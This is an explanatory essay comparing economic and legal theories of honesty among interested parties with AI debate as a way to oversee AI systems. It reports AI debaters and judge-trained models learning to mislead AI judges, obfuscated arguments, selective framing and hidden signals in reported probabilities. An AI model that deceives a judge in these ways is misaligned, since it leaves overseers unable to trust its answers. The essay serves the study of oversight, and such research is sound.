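Economists have proved that a judge can learn the whole truth from people who care only about winning, provided that lies are impossible, penalized or easy to check. Perjury law, bar discipline and loss of reputation all penalize lying. The theory of AI debate relies on checking instead, so that a debater who lies loses the debate. In theory this works for a very wide range of questions, but only if the debaters can find the flaws in each other's arguments.

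### When nobody can lie

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their model supply verifiable information. According to Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, this means they may leave things out but do not lie, even when a lie would help them.

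Suppose used cars have a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally common, and a seller knows the quality of his car. A buyer will pay $1,000 for each point of quality she expects. The seller may be vague but may not lie, so if his car has quality 3, he can say "at least 2" or nothing at all, but not "at least 4".

If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would expect a 3 and pay $3,000. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by saying so. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, worth $2,000 on average, so the seller with a 3 would speak up too. The seller with a 2 would then have the same reason to speak. The buyer ends up knowing the quality of every car, because only the seller of the worst one says nothing. Economists call this unravelling. A buyer who understands it can assume the worst about anything the seller doesn't disclose.

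Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advisers may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the parties want. A buyer like this needs no second adviser, but a less suspicious one might hear a dealer say that a car's quality is "at least 2" and guess 3.5. She would benefit from also hearing a rival dealer who knows the car and wants her to think badly of it. If the car is a 2, the rival will say "at most 2", and she can combine the two statements to learn that it is exactly 2. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires that someone wants the truth known, whatever it is.

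This is a good argument for hearing both sides if neither can lie. Sanchirico notes that some economists justify that assumption by mentioning that perjury is a crime. He objects that a court needs evidence to prove perjury, and the people who supply that evidence may also lie.

### When lying is free

If the seller can say anything, he will say 5 whatever the car is like. The buyer knows this, ignores him and pays $3,000. The rival doesn't help, because he says 1 about every car. Cleverer speeches would not help either, because any speech that persuades the buyer to pay more is equally useful to sellers of good and bad cars.

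Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still convey some information if the speaker and the listener want similar things, though the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but the result stands.

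For example, suppose that quality can be anything from 1 to 5, including fractions, and that the adviser is a friend of the buyer who earns a small commission. He wants her estimate to be exactly half a point too high. He can say "poor" for any car below 2 and "good" for any car above it, and she will estimate 1.5 or 3.5. If the car is exactly a 2, he would like her to estimate 2.5. Either word would put her estimate one point away from that, so he doesn't mind which he uses. He prefers "poor" for a worse car and "good" for a better one, so she can believe him. If he tried to be more precise, he would start to exaggerate. If he wanted her estimate to be a full point too high, she couldn't learn anything even from these two words.

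The parties to a lawsuit usually don't share the judge's interests, and neither do the debaters in the basic version of AI debate, who want opposite verdicts. If their statements were cheap talk, the judge would learn nothing from them.

### When lying has a price

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied the cases between these two extremes. The speaker can lie, but at a cost that rises faster than the size of the lie. The cost might be the expected penalty from a random audit, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. These closely resemble the terms on the right-hand side of the inequality for when lying benefits the speaker.

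Suppose that overstating a car's quality by one point costs the seller $600, and that the cost grows with the square of the lie's size, so a two-point lie costs $2,400. The last column of the table shows an outcome in which no seller can gain by changing their claim.

| True quality | Lying is impossible | Lying is free | A one-point lie costs $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives $1,000 | Says 5, receives $3,000 | Says 1, receives $1,000 |
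| 2 | Receives $2,000 | Says 5, receives $3,000 | Says 3, receives $2,000 |
| 3 | Receives $3,000 | Says 5, receives $3,000 | Says 4, receives $3,000 |
| 4 | Receives $4,000 | Says 5, receives $3,000 | Says 5, receives $4,500 |
| 5 | Receives $5,000 | Says 5, receives $3,000 | Says 5, receives $4,500 |

The seller of a 2 exaggerates because the buyer expects him to. If he truthfully said 2, she would take the car for a 1 and pay $1,000 less, so the $600 lie is worth telling. The seller of a 1 could also say 3, but that two-point lie would cost him more than he gained. The buyer can therefore work out the true quality of the three worst cars, even though two of their sellers lied. She can't tell a 4 from a 5, because the seller of a 5 has no higher number to claim.

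With only five possible qualities, a high enough cost would stop the exaggeration. Kartik's scale is continuous, which allows exaggerations small enough to carry almost no cost. However high the cost, some of the speakers with the most favourable facts therefore still make the same claim as each other, even though their facts differ. These speakers come close to telling the truth as the cost rises, and more of them make the largest claim available as it falls towards zero.

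A penalty can therefore help a judge learn the truth even if it makes few people honest, as long as it is heavier for large lies than for small ones. But the judge has to know roughly how much conscience and fear of punishment restrain the speaker. If the seller of a 1 had neither, he could say 3, and a buyer who assumed the usual restraints would believe the car was a 2.

In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet apply the same idea to two opponents in court. A plaintiff and a defendant both know the true damages, and a judge sets the award. Exaggerating by an amount *e* costs a party *e*²/2, for instance because expert witnesses charge more the further they depart from the truth.

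If only the plaintiff testifies, each extra unit he claims raises the award by one unit. He exaggerates until the cost of adding more equals the gain, which happens when his exaggeration, *e*, is 1. If the true damages are 10, he claims 11, and the judge, who expects this, subtracts 1. If both parties testify, the judge averages their figures, so an extra unit from either side moves the award by only half a unit. Each party then exaggerates by 0.5. The plaintiff claims 10.5, the defendant claims 9.5, and the judge awards 10.

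In this model the judge reaches the right answer with or without an opponent. Adding one halves the amount each party lies and reduces the total spent on lying from 0.5 to 0.25. If the parties speak in turn, both may tell the truth, because the second can answer an exaggeration with one of her own. But Emons and Fluet point out that they may equally well go on exaggerating as before.

In Emons and Fluet's model, the parties limit their exaggeration only because convincing false evidence is expensive to produce. If exaggeration were half as expensive, each party would exaggerate twice as much, and if it were free, nothing would limit their claims. Emons and Fluet leave perjury out of the model because the law against it "seems to be ineffective."

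The judge is also perfectly accurate only if the judge knows exactly what falsification costs and damages have no upper limit, so that a party can always make a larger claim. Vaccari (2023) also studies two well-informed opponents who can lie at a cost, and finds that in the most robust outcomes the decision-maker learns only part of the truth.

Sanchirico shows that a regulator can rely on evidence from a firm that will lie whenever lying pays. Suppose that obeying a rule costs the firm $100,000. If it has obeyed, it can produce convincing evidence of this for $20,000, but if it hasn't, faking the same evidence would cost $140,000. The regulator announces a $130,000 fine for any firm that does not produce the evidence. A firm that broke the rule would rather pay the fine than fake the evidence. Obeying and proving it costs $120,000 in total, which is less than the fine, so the firm obeys.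 The regulator never has to catch anyone lying, because faking the evidence costs so much more than producing it honestly.

### How AI debate replaces punishment with checking

The theory of AI debate depends on a similar advantage for the truth. Debaters aren't fined for lying, but Irving and colleagues argue that a good opponent can force a liar to defend a claim the judge can see is false. They illustrate this with prime numbers.

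Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 100. The answer is 25, but Alice says 26. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to the half she has miscounted, and she has to split that half the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 26 | 25 |
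| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 75–87 | 3 | 2 |
| 75–81 | 2 | 1 |
| 75–78 | 1 | 0 |
| 77–78 | 1 | 0 |
| 77 | 1 | 0 |

After seven splits, Alice claims that 77 is prime. The judge sees that it is 7 × 11, and Bob wins. The judge added a few small numbers and checked one claim, without counting the primes. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough. If Alice had given the correct count each time, Bob would have had no false figure to attack and would have lost. Against a capable opponent, then, a debater gains nothing by lying, even without an outside penalty.

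Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Alone, a judge who can do only quick calculations can answer only questions that have a quick solution. With one adviser, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, like a large sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can reach the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems using an amount of memory that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, though it may take an impractically long time.

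One such problem is working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly. The debaters can settle it by playing the game. The judge can check that their moves are legal and count the score without understanding the moves.

The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to show whether real debates work the same way. People may keep a false belief however well a debater argues against it.

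The dispute must also end in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues say that a debate about a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Much courtroom testimony has this problem. If two people disagree about what one of them said in private, their lawyers can narrow the dispute to a single sentence, and the jury will still have only one person's word against the other's. Courts need some other reason to expect honesty about such facts, such as conscience or fear of a perjury charge, and the theory of AI debate doesn't provide one.

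### Arguments too large to check

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. AI researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Bob knows she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. She must be wrong about at least one range, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which. Factoring a number like this is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty.

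If Bob guesses a range that contains no factor, Alice wins. If he guesses correctly, she divides that range into ten smaller ones. If her argument has a single flaw and the debate lasts five rounds, he would find the flaw by guessing only once in 100,000 debates. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but she can win without knowing. In this example the judge could also run the quick test, but researchers want debate to work on questions for which the judge has no such test.

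Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that obfuscation has also appeared in experiments without anyone planning it. One solution, which Brown-Cohen and two colleagues proposed in 2024, is to make one debater write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. For a large computer program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up the main attraction of debate, that the debaters need to examine only a small part of a long argument.

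### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest new rules under which Bob does not have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim into smaller ones.
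4. They continue until the claim is small enough for a human judge to decide.

Alice scores points when Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted, and Bob loses the same number. In each round, his error is the difference between his probability for a claim and the probability implied by his new probabilities for its parts. At the end, it is the difference between his last probability and the judge's decision.

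Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob says each has a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she again hides the flaw among ten parts, his next error is about one point. Alice can't reliably say where he is wrong, so her reward is very small. Bob now wins if nobody can find the flaw, whereas Alice won under the old rules. Similarly, the prosecution in a criminal trial loses if the jury can't tell who is right.

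These rules create a new risk for an honest Alice, because Bob could attack a sound argument by expressing a little doubt about every part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that she can win therefore applies only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes to the probabilities of its parts cannot greatly change the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies have found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But a mathematical proof may have 100 steps and need all of them. If each step has a 1% chance of containing an error, the chance that the proof contains one could be as high as 100%. Alice may therefore lose with a correct proof.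 The researchers suggest that proof-checking software could handle mathematical claims separately.

They accept this loss because an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument, whether or not it is stable. The rules are more likely to reject something true than to accept something false. This is sensible for safety, but it limits the questions debate can settle.

The guarantees also require that an honest Alice can answer every smaller claim her argument could lead to. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round. Alice can therefore divide her argument into only a few parts at a time. The guarantees describe averages over many questions and assume that the human judge is right about the final claim.

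The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not how to create one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct him with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it needs the correct answers. Developers would have to find him through training, which might not succeed. An early version of the paper also defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem.

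### Correct verdicts and selective framing

These theorems concern only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. As Holland and colleagues point out, a debater can still choose which facts to mention, in what order, and how to frame them. For example, a debater who correctly argues that a drug works might keep mentioning a competing drug's side effects, leaving the judge with an unfairly bad opinion of that drug.

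Holland and colleagues' mathematical model covers a simpler kind of influence, in which a debater hides information in tiny adjustments to the probabilities it reports. They propose checking whether the adjustments lean the same way over a series of rounds. This would leave less room for hidden signals but give the judge more work, and it would not stop a debater from choosing which accurate facts to present.

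An opponent who cares only about the verdict has no reason to correct a false impression that doesn't affect it. The judge's scepticism isn't much help either. The car buyer could learn from the seller's silence because she knew he was hiding the car's quality, but a judge deciding whether one drug works may not realise that the debater is also shaping her opinion of another, so she has no reason to ask what it has left out.

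## How much of human advocates' honesty the penalties explain

Fines, prison and disbarment probably do little to keep people honest when they stand to gain a great deal from a lie, because the chance of punishment seems very small. An opponent who may expose the lie before the verdict is often a stronger deterrent. Many people also dislike lying even when nobody can catch them, but in one experiment this dislike seemed to disappear among people assigned to mislead others.

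The claim that honest advocacy depends on outside penalties has three premises, all doubtful or unproven: advocates are mostly honest even when lying would benefit them, they would lie if nothing but the verdict mattered, and the penalties are large and likely enough to stop them.

### Honesty that costs nothing

Nobody knows how often advocates and witnesses tell the truth when a lie would help them, and the small numbers of perjury prosecutions and disciplined lawyers don't settle the question.

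People in court also often tell the truth because it helps them. A driver who had a green light gains by saying so. *Dueling Experts* models trials mathematically, with two partisan experts who each present genuine evidence if it supports their side and fabricate evidence if it doesn't. In each trial, one expert is therefore honest, which can be misleading, because that expert would have fabricated evidence for the other side.

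Other honest witnesses have no stake in the verdict, and some people who want to deceive a court do so by leaving things out or saying true things that mislead. Penalties can only explain the honesty of people who would have gained from a lie but told the truth, and courts keep no record of such people.

### A $40 million penalty

Suppose a lie would raise a party's chance of winning $1 million by 20 percentage points, and authorities punish one liar in 200. The lie is worth $200,000 on average. To deter someone who cares only about money, the expected penalty must be at least as large, so the penalty itself must be worth

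**$200,000 ÷ (1/200) = $40 million**

Most people don't have that much money, so no fine could take it from them. Even the usual federal maximum of five years in prison would be a large enough penalty only for someone who would pay $8 million to avoid each year in prison. The one-in-200 figure is an illustration, but even if authorities caught one liar in 20, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing $4 million.

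The answer changes a great deal with the speaker's stake in the verdict:

| Speaker | Stake | Average gain from the lie | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to the case | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $40 million |
| Lawyer who gets a third of the award | $333,000 | $67,000 | $13 million |
| Employee who expects a $5,000 bonus if her company wins | $5,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Bystander | $0 | $0 | None |

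Rare punishment may be enough to deter the employee from lying, since a perjury conviction could easily cost her more than $200,000 in lost earnings. It is not enough to deter the party or the lawyer, so if they are usually honest, something else must also be deterring them.

People may overestimate the risk of punishment. A penalty worth $1 million would deter the party if he thought his chance of suffering it was one in five, 40 times the chance in the example. Reading about a famous case like Jeffrey Archer's might lead people to overestimate it that much, but there seems to be no good evidence of how likely lawyers or witnesses think punishment is.

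Reputation could also explain the part of lawyers' honesty that penalties don't, since lawyers are much more likely to lose a judge's trust than to pay a fine. In the earlier example of a lawyer with an established practice, a 30% chance of exposure was enough to make a similar lie not worth telling. But reputation doesn't explain honesty in her client, who may never see the judge again.

The remaining possibility is that lying is more common than it looks, particularly among parties with a lot at stake. This is plausible because many exonerations involve false accusations, but exonerations are too unusual a group of cases to show how common lying is.

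### The opponent's effect on the calculation

The 20-point gain in that example shrinks if the opponent may expose the lie before the verdict.

In a hypothetical case, a party has a 50% chance of winning if he tells the truth, 70% if he lies and isn't exposed, and 10% if the other side exposes the lie and the jurors stop believing him. The last column again assumes that authorities punish one liar in 200.

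| Chance of exposure before the verdict | Effect of lying on the chance of winning | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20 points | $40 million |
| 10% | +14 points | $28 million |
| 20% | +8 points | $16 million |
| 30% | +2 points | $4 million |
| 40% | −4 points | None |

Once the chance of exposure passes one in three, lying makes him less likely to win, so he should tell the truth even if perjury is legal. A competent opponent with access to documents and other witnesses could plausibly expose a third of the lies about some subjects, but it is hard to imagine prosecutors punishing a third of all liars.

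The risk of being exposed by the opponent does little to deter people who expect to lose. If a party has a 5% chance of winning with the truth and a 25% chance with an undetected lie, lying improves his chances unless the risk of exposure is above 80%, even if exposure makes defeat certain. Exposure would take away only the 5% chance he had by telling the truth, so it takes an outside penalty or his conscience to stop him. The opponent also does little to deter lies about private conversations and other facts that nobody else can check.

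Lawyers disagree about how well cross-examination exposes lies. Wigmore, the evidence scholar, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." The legal historian John Langbein replied that this was "nothing more than an article of faith." *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination* quotes both and notes that most critics worry about false positives, where a skilful lawyer makes an honest witness look unreliable. This seems to have happened to the newspaper's witnesses in Archer's libel trial. If honest witnesses often lose as much credibility as liars, telling the truth protects them less, and the opponent deters lying less than the table suggests.

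### Lying when nobody can check

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) tested economists' long-standing assumption that people will make whatever claim pays best if nobody can catch them. It combined data from 90 experiments with 44,390 people in 47 countries, about half of them students. Typically, each participant rolled a die in private and was paid according to the number they reported. The experimenters could not tell whether any one person had lied, but they could compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

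On average, participants gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If a reported die roll paid $1 per dot, an honest group would average $3.50, a group that always claimed the maximum would average $6, and a group that lied as much as the participants did on average would get about $4.09.

Abeler and colleagues found that raising the stakes made little difference to how much people lied, although the most anyone could gain was about $50. People who had repeated chances to lie did not learn to lie more. Some seem to have told smaller lies than they could have. In almost all experiments with a six-sided die, more participants reported the second-best number than the one in six expected by chance, perhaps because it looked less suspicious than the best one.

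Abeler and colleagues also ran four new tests, on more than 1,600 people in total. In one test, a computer made the random draw, so the researchers could later see the true result. Participants exaggerated less, even though the procedure was designed to reassure them that lying would have no later consequences. The researchers concluded that people want to be honest and also want others to see them as honest. The second motive is close to a concern for reputation, but it can influence people who have no future business to lose.

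It is unclear how far this applies to paid advocates. The largest gain in the experiments was $50, and people who would refuse to lie for that much might do so for the $200,000 in the earlier example. The participants also had no client relying on them and no opponent they believed was lying. A lawyer may feel that loyalty to her client excuses a deception she would be ashamed of elsewhere. On the other hand, she has joined a profession that teaches its members not to lie to judges, and she would have to lie in public.

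### When misleading people is the job

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) ran an experiment closer to a trial. Two students saw the answer to a multiple-choice maths problem, and each then recommended one of two answers to a group of usually 11 others. One adviser gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other had the opposite incentives. Listeners knew that one of the two wanted to mislead them, but not which one. The advisers were anonymous and changed from problem to problem, so they could not build reputations.

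When Boudreau and McCubbins charged advisers $15 for each lie, truthful statements became 44 percentage points more likely than with no penalty. This is unsurprising, because no lie could earn that much. But a $1 penalty raised truthfulness by 41 points, even though an adviser gained $1 for each listener who switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and could earn $5.50 instead of losing $5.50 by misleading the whole group. The penalty would outweigh the gain only if the adviser expected a lie to change less than one answer on average, for example because the problem was easy. Another explanation is that the penalty made lying feel like breaking a rule instead of playing the game. If so, modest penalties may deter lying in court more than their dollar value suggests.

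The sample was small, however, and the true effect of the $1 penalty could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 to 67 points. The penalty was also certain, because the researchers knew the answers and charged for every lie. In another version, they checked statements only half the time and charged $1 for each lie they caught. Truthfulness still rose by about 41 points, but a one-in-two chance of punishment is 100 times as high as one in 200.

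Boudreau and McCubbins also tried letting the advisers give reasons and answer each other's arguments, with no penalty for lying. The adviser who was paid to mislead then lied every time. In the die experiments, by contrast, people mostly held back from lying, though they were just as safe from punishment. Neither having an opponent nor any dislike of lying they had was enough to keep these advisers honest.

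Even so, listeners who read these exchanges were about 44 points more likely to answer correctly than people who worked alone. With a $1 penalty and no exchange of reasons, the improvement was 51 points. An audience can therefore learn a lot from an argument in which one side always lies, if it can follow the reasons. The problems came from a university entrance test, and a listener who saw the right method could check the answer. A jury often can't do that with a dispute between experts. A later paper, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), found that competing testimony alone did not bring less knowledgeable listeners up to the level of more knowledgeable ones.

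### Facts from friends of the court

Amicus briefs are written arguments from people or organisations that are not parties to a case. At the US Supreme Court, they often make factual claims, such as medical findings or crime statistics. The people who write them do not normally swear to these claims or face cross-examination, so they run less risk than a trial witness if a claim is false.

In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts*, Larsen (2014) studied cases in which Supreme Court justices relied on factual claims from amicus briefs. She describes the Court as flooded with "eleventh-hour, untested, advocacy-motivated claims of factual expertise." She found that the parties did not adequately check these claims, and that justices cited the brief as the authority instead of its underlying source. According to Today's General Counsel's *Dodgy Data From Amicus Briefs Influencing The Supreme Court*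 (2014), the New York Times counted 124 citations of amicus briefs for factual statistics between 2008 and 2013. Some recent briefs had supported their facts with blog posts, emails or studies that the group filing the brief had paid for.

This is roughly what one would expect if penalties and cross-examination keep testimony honest. But both are weaker for amicus briefs, so the briefs can't show which matters more. An organisation may also sincerely believe a poor study that supports its cause, so citing a bad source isn't necessarily lying. Nobody has compared the error rate in these briefs with that in sworn testimony, which partisan experts also provide.

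Some penalties remain, because the lawyers who sign the briefs still have a duty of candor and many have reputations to protect. *The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins, 2016) describes how specialist Supreme Court lawyers recruit suitable organisations and coordinate what they say. These specialists appear before the same justices repeatedly, so they have a reason to avoid claims that might embarrass them. They also have a reason to find friendly organisations to make claims that the party's own lawyer would rather not make.

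### Invented facts in student debates

Competitive debate is in some ways a better comparison, because students argue assigned sides before a judge and leagues differ in how they treat false evidence. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) sets strict rules for American school debates. A debater who changes a quotation enough to alter its conclusion, for example by deleting the word "not", loses the debate and is disqualified from the tournament. The same penalty applies to a debater who cites nonexistent evidence or can't produce the source on request, although one who finds the source within 20 minutes of the debate may escape disqualification. In serious cases the association can inform the student's school or revoke their membership.

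These penalties are much more likely than a perjury charge, because an opponent can demand the source during the debate. A team can also make a formal accusation, which stops the debate while the judge examines the evidence. If the judge rejects the accusation, the accusing team loses. This discourages frivolous accusations, but also some justified ones. A team with a 60% chance of winning without making an accusation, and which cares only about that debate, should accuse its opponents only if it is more than 60% sure of proving the violation. It can still criticise the evidence informally without taking this risk.

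The rules apply mainly to quotations and citations. The association treats a claim with no source as the debater's opinion, so a student who invents a statistic without attributing it to anyone has not fabricated evidence under the rules. The judge may still find the statistic unconvincing.

The World Universities Debating Championship uses a parliamentary format, in which teams have 15 minutes to prepare and may not look anything up online. In an older edition of its manual, WUDC (2023) asked judges to think like an "ordinary intelligent voter" and set aside specialist knowledge. Judges were to give some credit to any claim that was not wildly implausible or contradictory, unless another team rebutted it. A judge who knew that an obscure statistic was false was therefore supposed to leave it for the opponents to rebut. The manual's guidance on persuasion and rebuttal included no separate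 penalty for making up facts.

Some students do take advantage of such freedom. According to Rozinski's *Verifying the Accuracy of Information Presented in Debate* (2025), debaters who are short of facts sometimes invent them, and an invention stands for the rest of the debate if the opponent doesn't challenge it. Rozinski, who teaches debate to university students, deducts points for false statements even when the opponent misses them, partly because a student can save a false claim for the last speech, when nobody can reply. But he admits that he can't check everything or reliably tell an invention from an honest mistake.

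His experience suggests that opponents alone don't stop all fabrication, but he gives no figures. Even if researchers counted false claims in both kinds of debate, they couldn't attribute the difference to penalties alone. Students in the American league can research a published topic in advance and win by quoting sources, whereas parliamentary debaters rely on memory and general reasoning. The two groups would probably make different numbers of false statements even under identical rules. A league may also have adopted strict rules because its members were fabricating evidence, so fabrication could be more common in leagues with strict rules even if the rules reduced it.

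A debate league could measure how much the threat of disqualification keeps students honest by suspending it at randomly chosen tournaments, keeping everything else the same, and checking every factual claim the students make. Courts could hardly suspend the penalties for perjury to run the same test.

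## What an AI debater loses by lying when only the judge rewards it

In the basic version of AI debate, a debater loses nothing if it wins by deceiving the judge, and training makes it more likely to deceive the next judge in the same way. Its opponent can prevent this by exposing the lie before the verdict. In experiments published in 2026, opponents often helped judges reject wrong answers, but some learned to mislead the judge themselves.

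The argument against treating courts as a precedent for AI debate has four steps:

1. Human advocates are honest partly because of outside penalties.
2. A debater whose training rewards only the verdict faces no outside penalties.
3. Nothing else in AI debate takes their place.
4. The record of courts is therefore poor evidence that AI debaters will tell the truth.

Nobody has shown how much of human advocates' honesty comes from outside penalties, though the risk of losing a judge's trust probably restrains some lawyers. AI debaters seem to face no equivalent penalties. But a good opponent can make a debater lose for lying, so the claim that nothing takes the penalties' place is the weakest step in the argument.

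### No oath, licence or career

A witness who lies under oath can go to prison. A developer could make an AI debater swear an oath too, but nobody could prosecute the debater for breaking it. In experiments, oaths without legal force made some people more honest, but those people probably disliked lying already.

A lawyer who lies can lose her licence. The nearest equivalent for an AI debater would be its developer ceasing to use it. That would deter the debater only if it foresaw the decision and tried to avoid it, and rewarding it for winning verdicts does not train it to do either.

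A lawyer also has a career to protect, because judges and opponents remember her. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters at Google DeepMind with an AI judge that had no memory of earlier debates. It was given only the current question, the proposed solution and the opponent's criticism. Training changed the debaters but never the judge, so a trick that fooled it once could fool it in the next thousand debates. Many federal judges, by contrast, grew suspicious of Justice Department lawyers within months.

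Giving the judge a memory might not help. One model played both sides in this experiment, so a judge who learned that the model had lied would have equal reason to distrust both debaters, including the one telling the truth.

### How training rewards a successful lie

Training gives a debater something like a career, because each verdict affects how the model argues in later debates. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge voted eight times on each debate, and a debater's reward was roughly the share of votes it won.

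Suppose an honest answer to a hard question would win four votes and a reward of 0.5, while a false answer would win only two votes and a reward of 0.25 because the opponent exposes it. Training then makes the model less likely to give that kind of false answer. This deterrent is much more dependable than a perjury charge because it follows every lost debate, while prosecutors may never hear of most lies.

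But if the false answer wins six votes, its reward is 0.75, and training makes that answer more likely. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever came before a high reward.

| What happens to the lie | Effect on a lawyer | Effect on an AI debater |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent exposes it before the verdict | Probably loses the case and the judge's trust, and may pay a fine | Probably loses the debate, so training discourages the lie |
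| It wins, and someone exposes it later | May lose the award, her licence and other people's trust | Keeps the reward, so training encourages the lie |
| It wins, and nobody ever finds out | Keeps the benefit, perhaps with a guilty conscience | Keeps the reward, so training encourages the lie |

Repeated debates therefore discourage lying, as a reputation does, only when the lies fail. Jeffrey Archer won a libel case in 1987 with a false story and was jailed for perjury over it in 2001. An AI debater rewarded only by the judge would have learned from the 1987 verdict that the story worked, and no later penalty would have corrected that lesson.

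*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied models trained on AI judges' scores. The models that scored best had learned to write in ways that misled the judge. The same tricks also misled the AI judge used in Arena-Hard, a common benchmark.

In a debate, the opponent is learning too, so a lie that works at first may fail once the opponent learns to answer it. This can take a long time. When Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to convince the judge, the critic learned only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic and the judge too hard to persuade.

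### Honesty left over from other training

A debater's nearest counterpart to a conscience is any honesty it keeps from the training it received before it began debating.

In 2025 Carro and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs affect how well it debates. They asked four models 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across rewordings. The models then debated these questions before an AI judge, sometimes defending the view they had expressed and sometimes opposing it. They were more persuasive when they defended it.

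This result resembles being a bad liar more than having a conscience. A witness who blushes when he lies is less likely to win by lying, even if he feels no guilt. In the inequality for when lying is worthwhile, blushing lowers p₁, the chance of winning with the lie, but does not change D, the discomfort term. Training on verdicts could also remove this disadvantage, because a model would win more often if it learned to argue equally well for views it did not hold.

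Two other results from the same experiment suggest that any conscience the models had was weak. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described to the model a judge whose values conflicted with its own, then let it choose a side. The models tended to choose the side they could expect the judge to favour. Another AI model also compared pairs of arguments and rated those that went against a debater's own view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

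Unlike Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues trained their models to win. In one version they also gave the model a prompt meant to make it misbehave, but its answers still became more accurate during training. If a reward for winning verdicts can overcome an instruction to behave badly, it can probably also overcome a habit of honesty on questions where the honest answer loses.

### Questioning copies of a debater

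If we can't rely on punishment or conscience to keep a debater honest, we have to rely on its opponent to refute its lies, and the opponent can refute a claim only after working out what it means. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI staged debates between people about tricky physics problems. The dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by changing the subject, pretending not to understand a question, or switching between two meanings of a vague phrase.

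Suppose Alice claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She says that three of them are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob challenges the lower half, and 5 and 7 if he challenges the upper half. Either list looks fine by itself, because "between" can include the end points. A judge who looks at only one half will not see that she has counted 5 twice.

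The researchers solved this by letting Bob question a copy of Alice that was taken from an earlier point in the debate and cannot communicate with her. Bob asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the upper half contains only one prime, and Alice's claim of two is false. If the copy says yes, Alice can't also count 5 in the lower half. If Alice later gives a different answer from her copy, Bob can quote both to the judge. The judge sees the questioning only if a debater quotes it, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

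Questioning a copy of an AI debater separately is similar to police questioning two suspects in separate rooms, though a court could never question a copy of a human witness. Two honest suspects may remember an event differently, but a copy knows everything the debater knew at the point it was copied from.

The OpenAI researchers approximated copies with teams of two, in which one person answered from the other's notes. They found the method promising in several practical examples. In theory, it also widens the range of problems that debate can settle.

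Questioning separate copies of a debater works best when the debater invents answers as the debate goes along. It works less well against a simple false story, which every copy can tell consistently. It doesn't help when neither debater knows where a long argument goes wrong. Like human cross-examination, it can also hurt an honest debater, because an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest copies answer differently.

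### When a critic helps the judge

In experiments before 2026, debate tended to beat consultancy when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, but its advantage was smaller or absent when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

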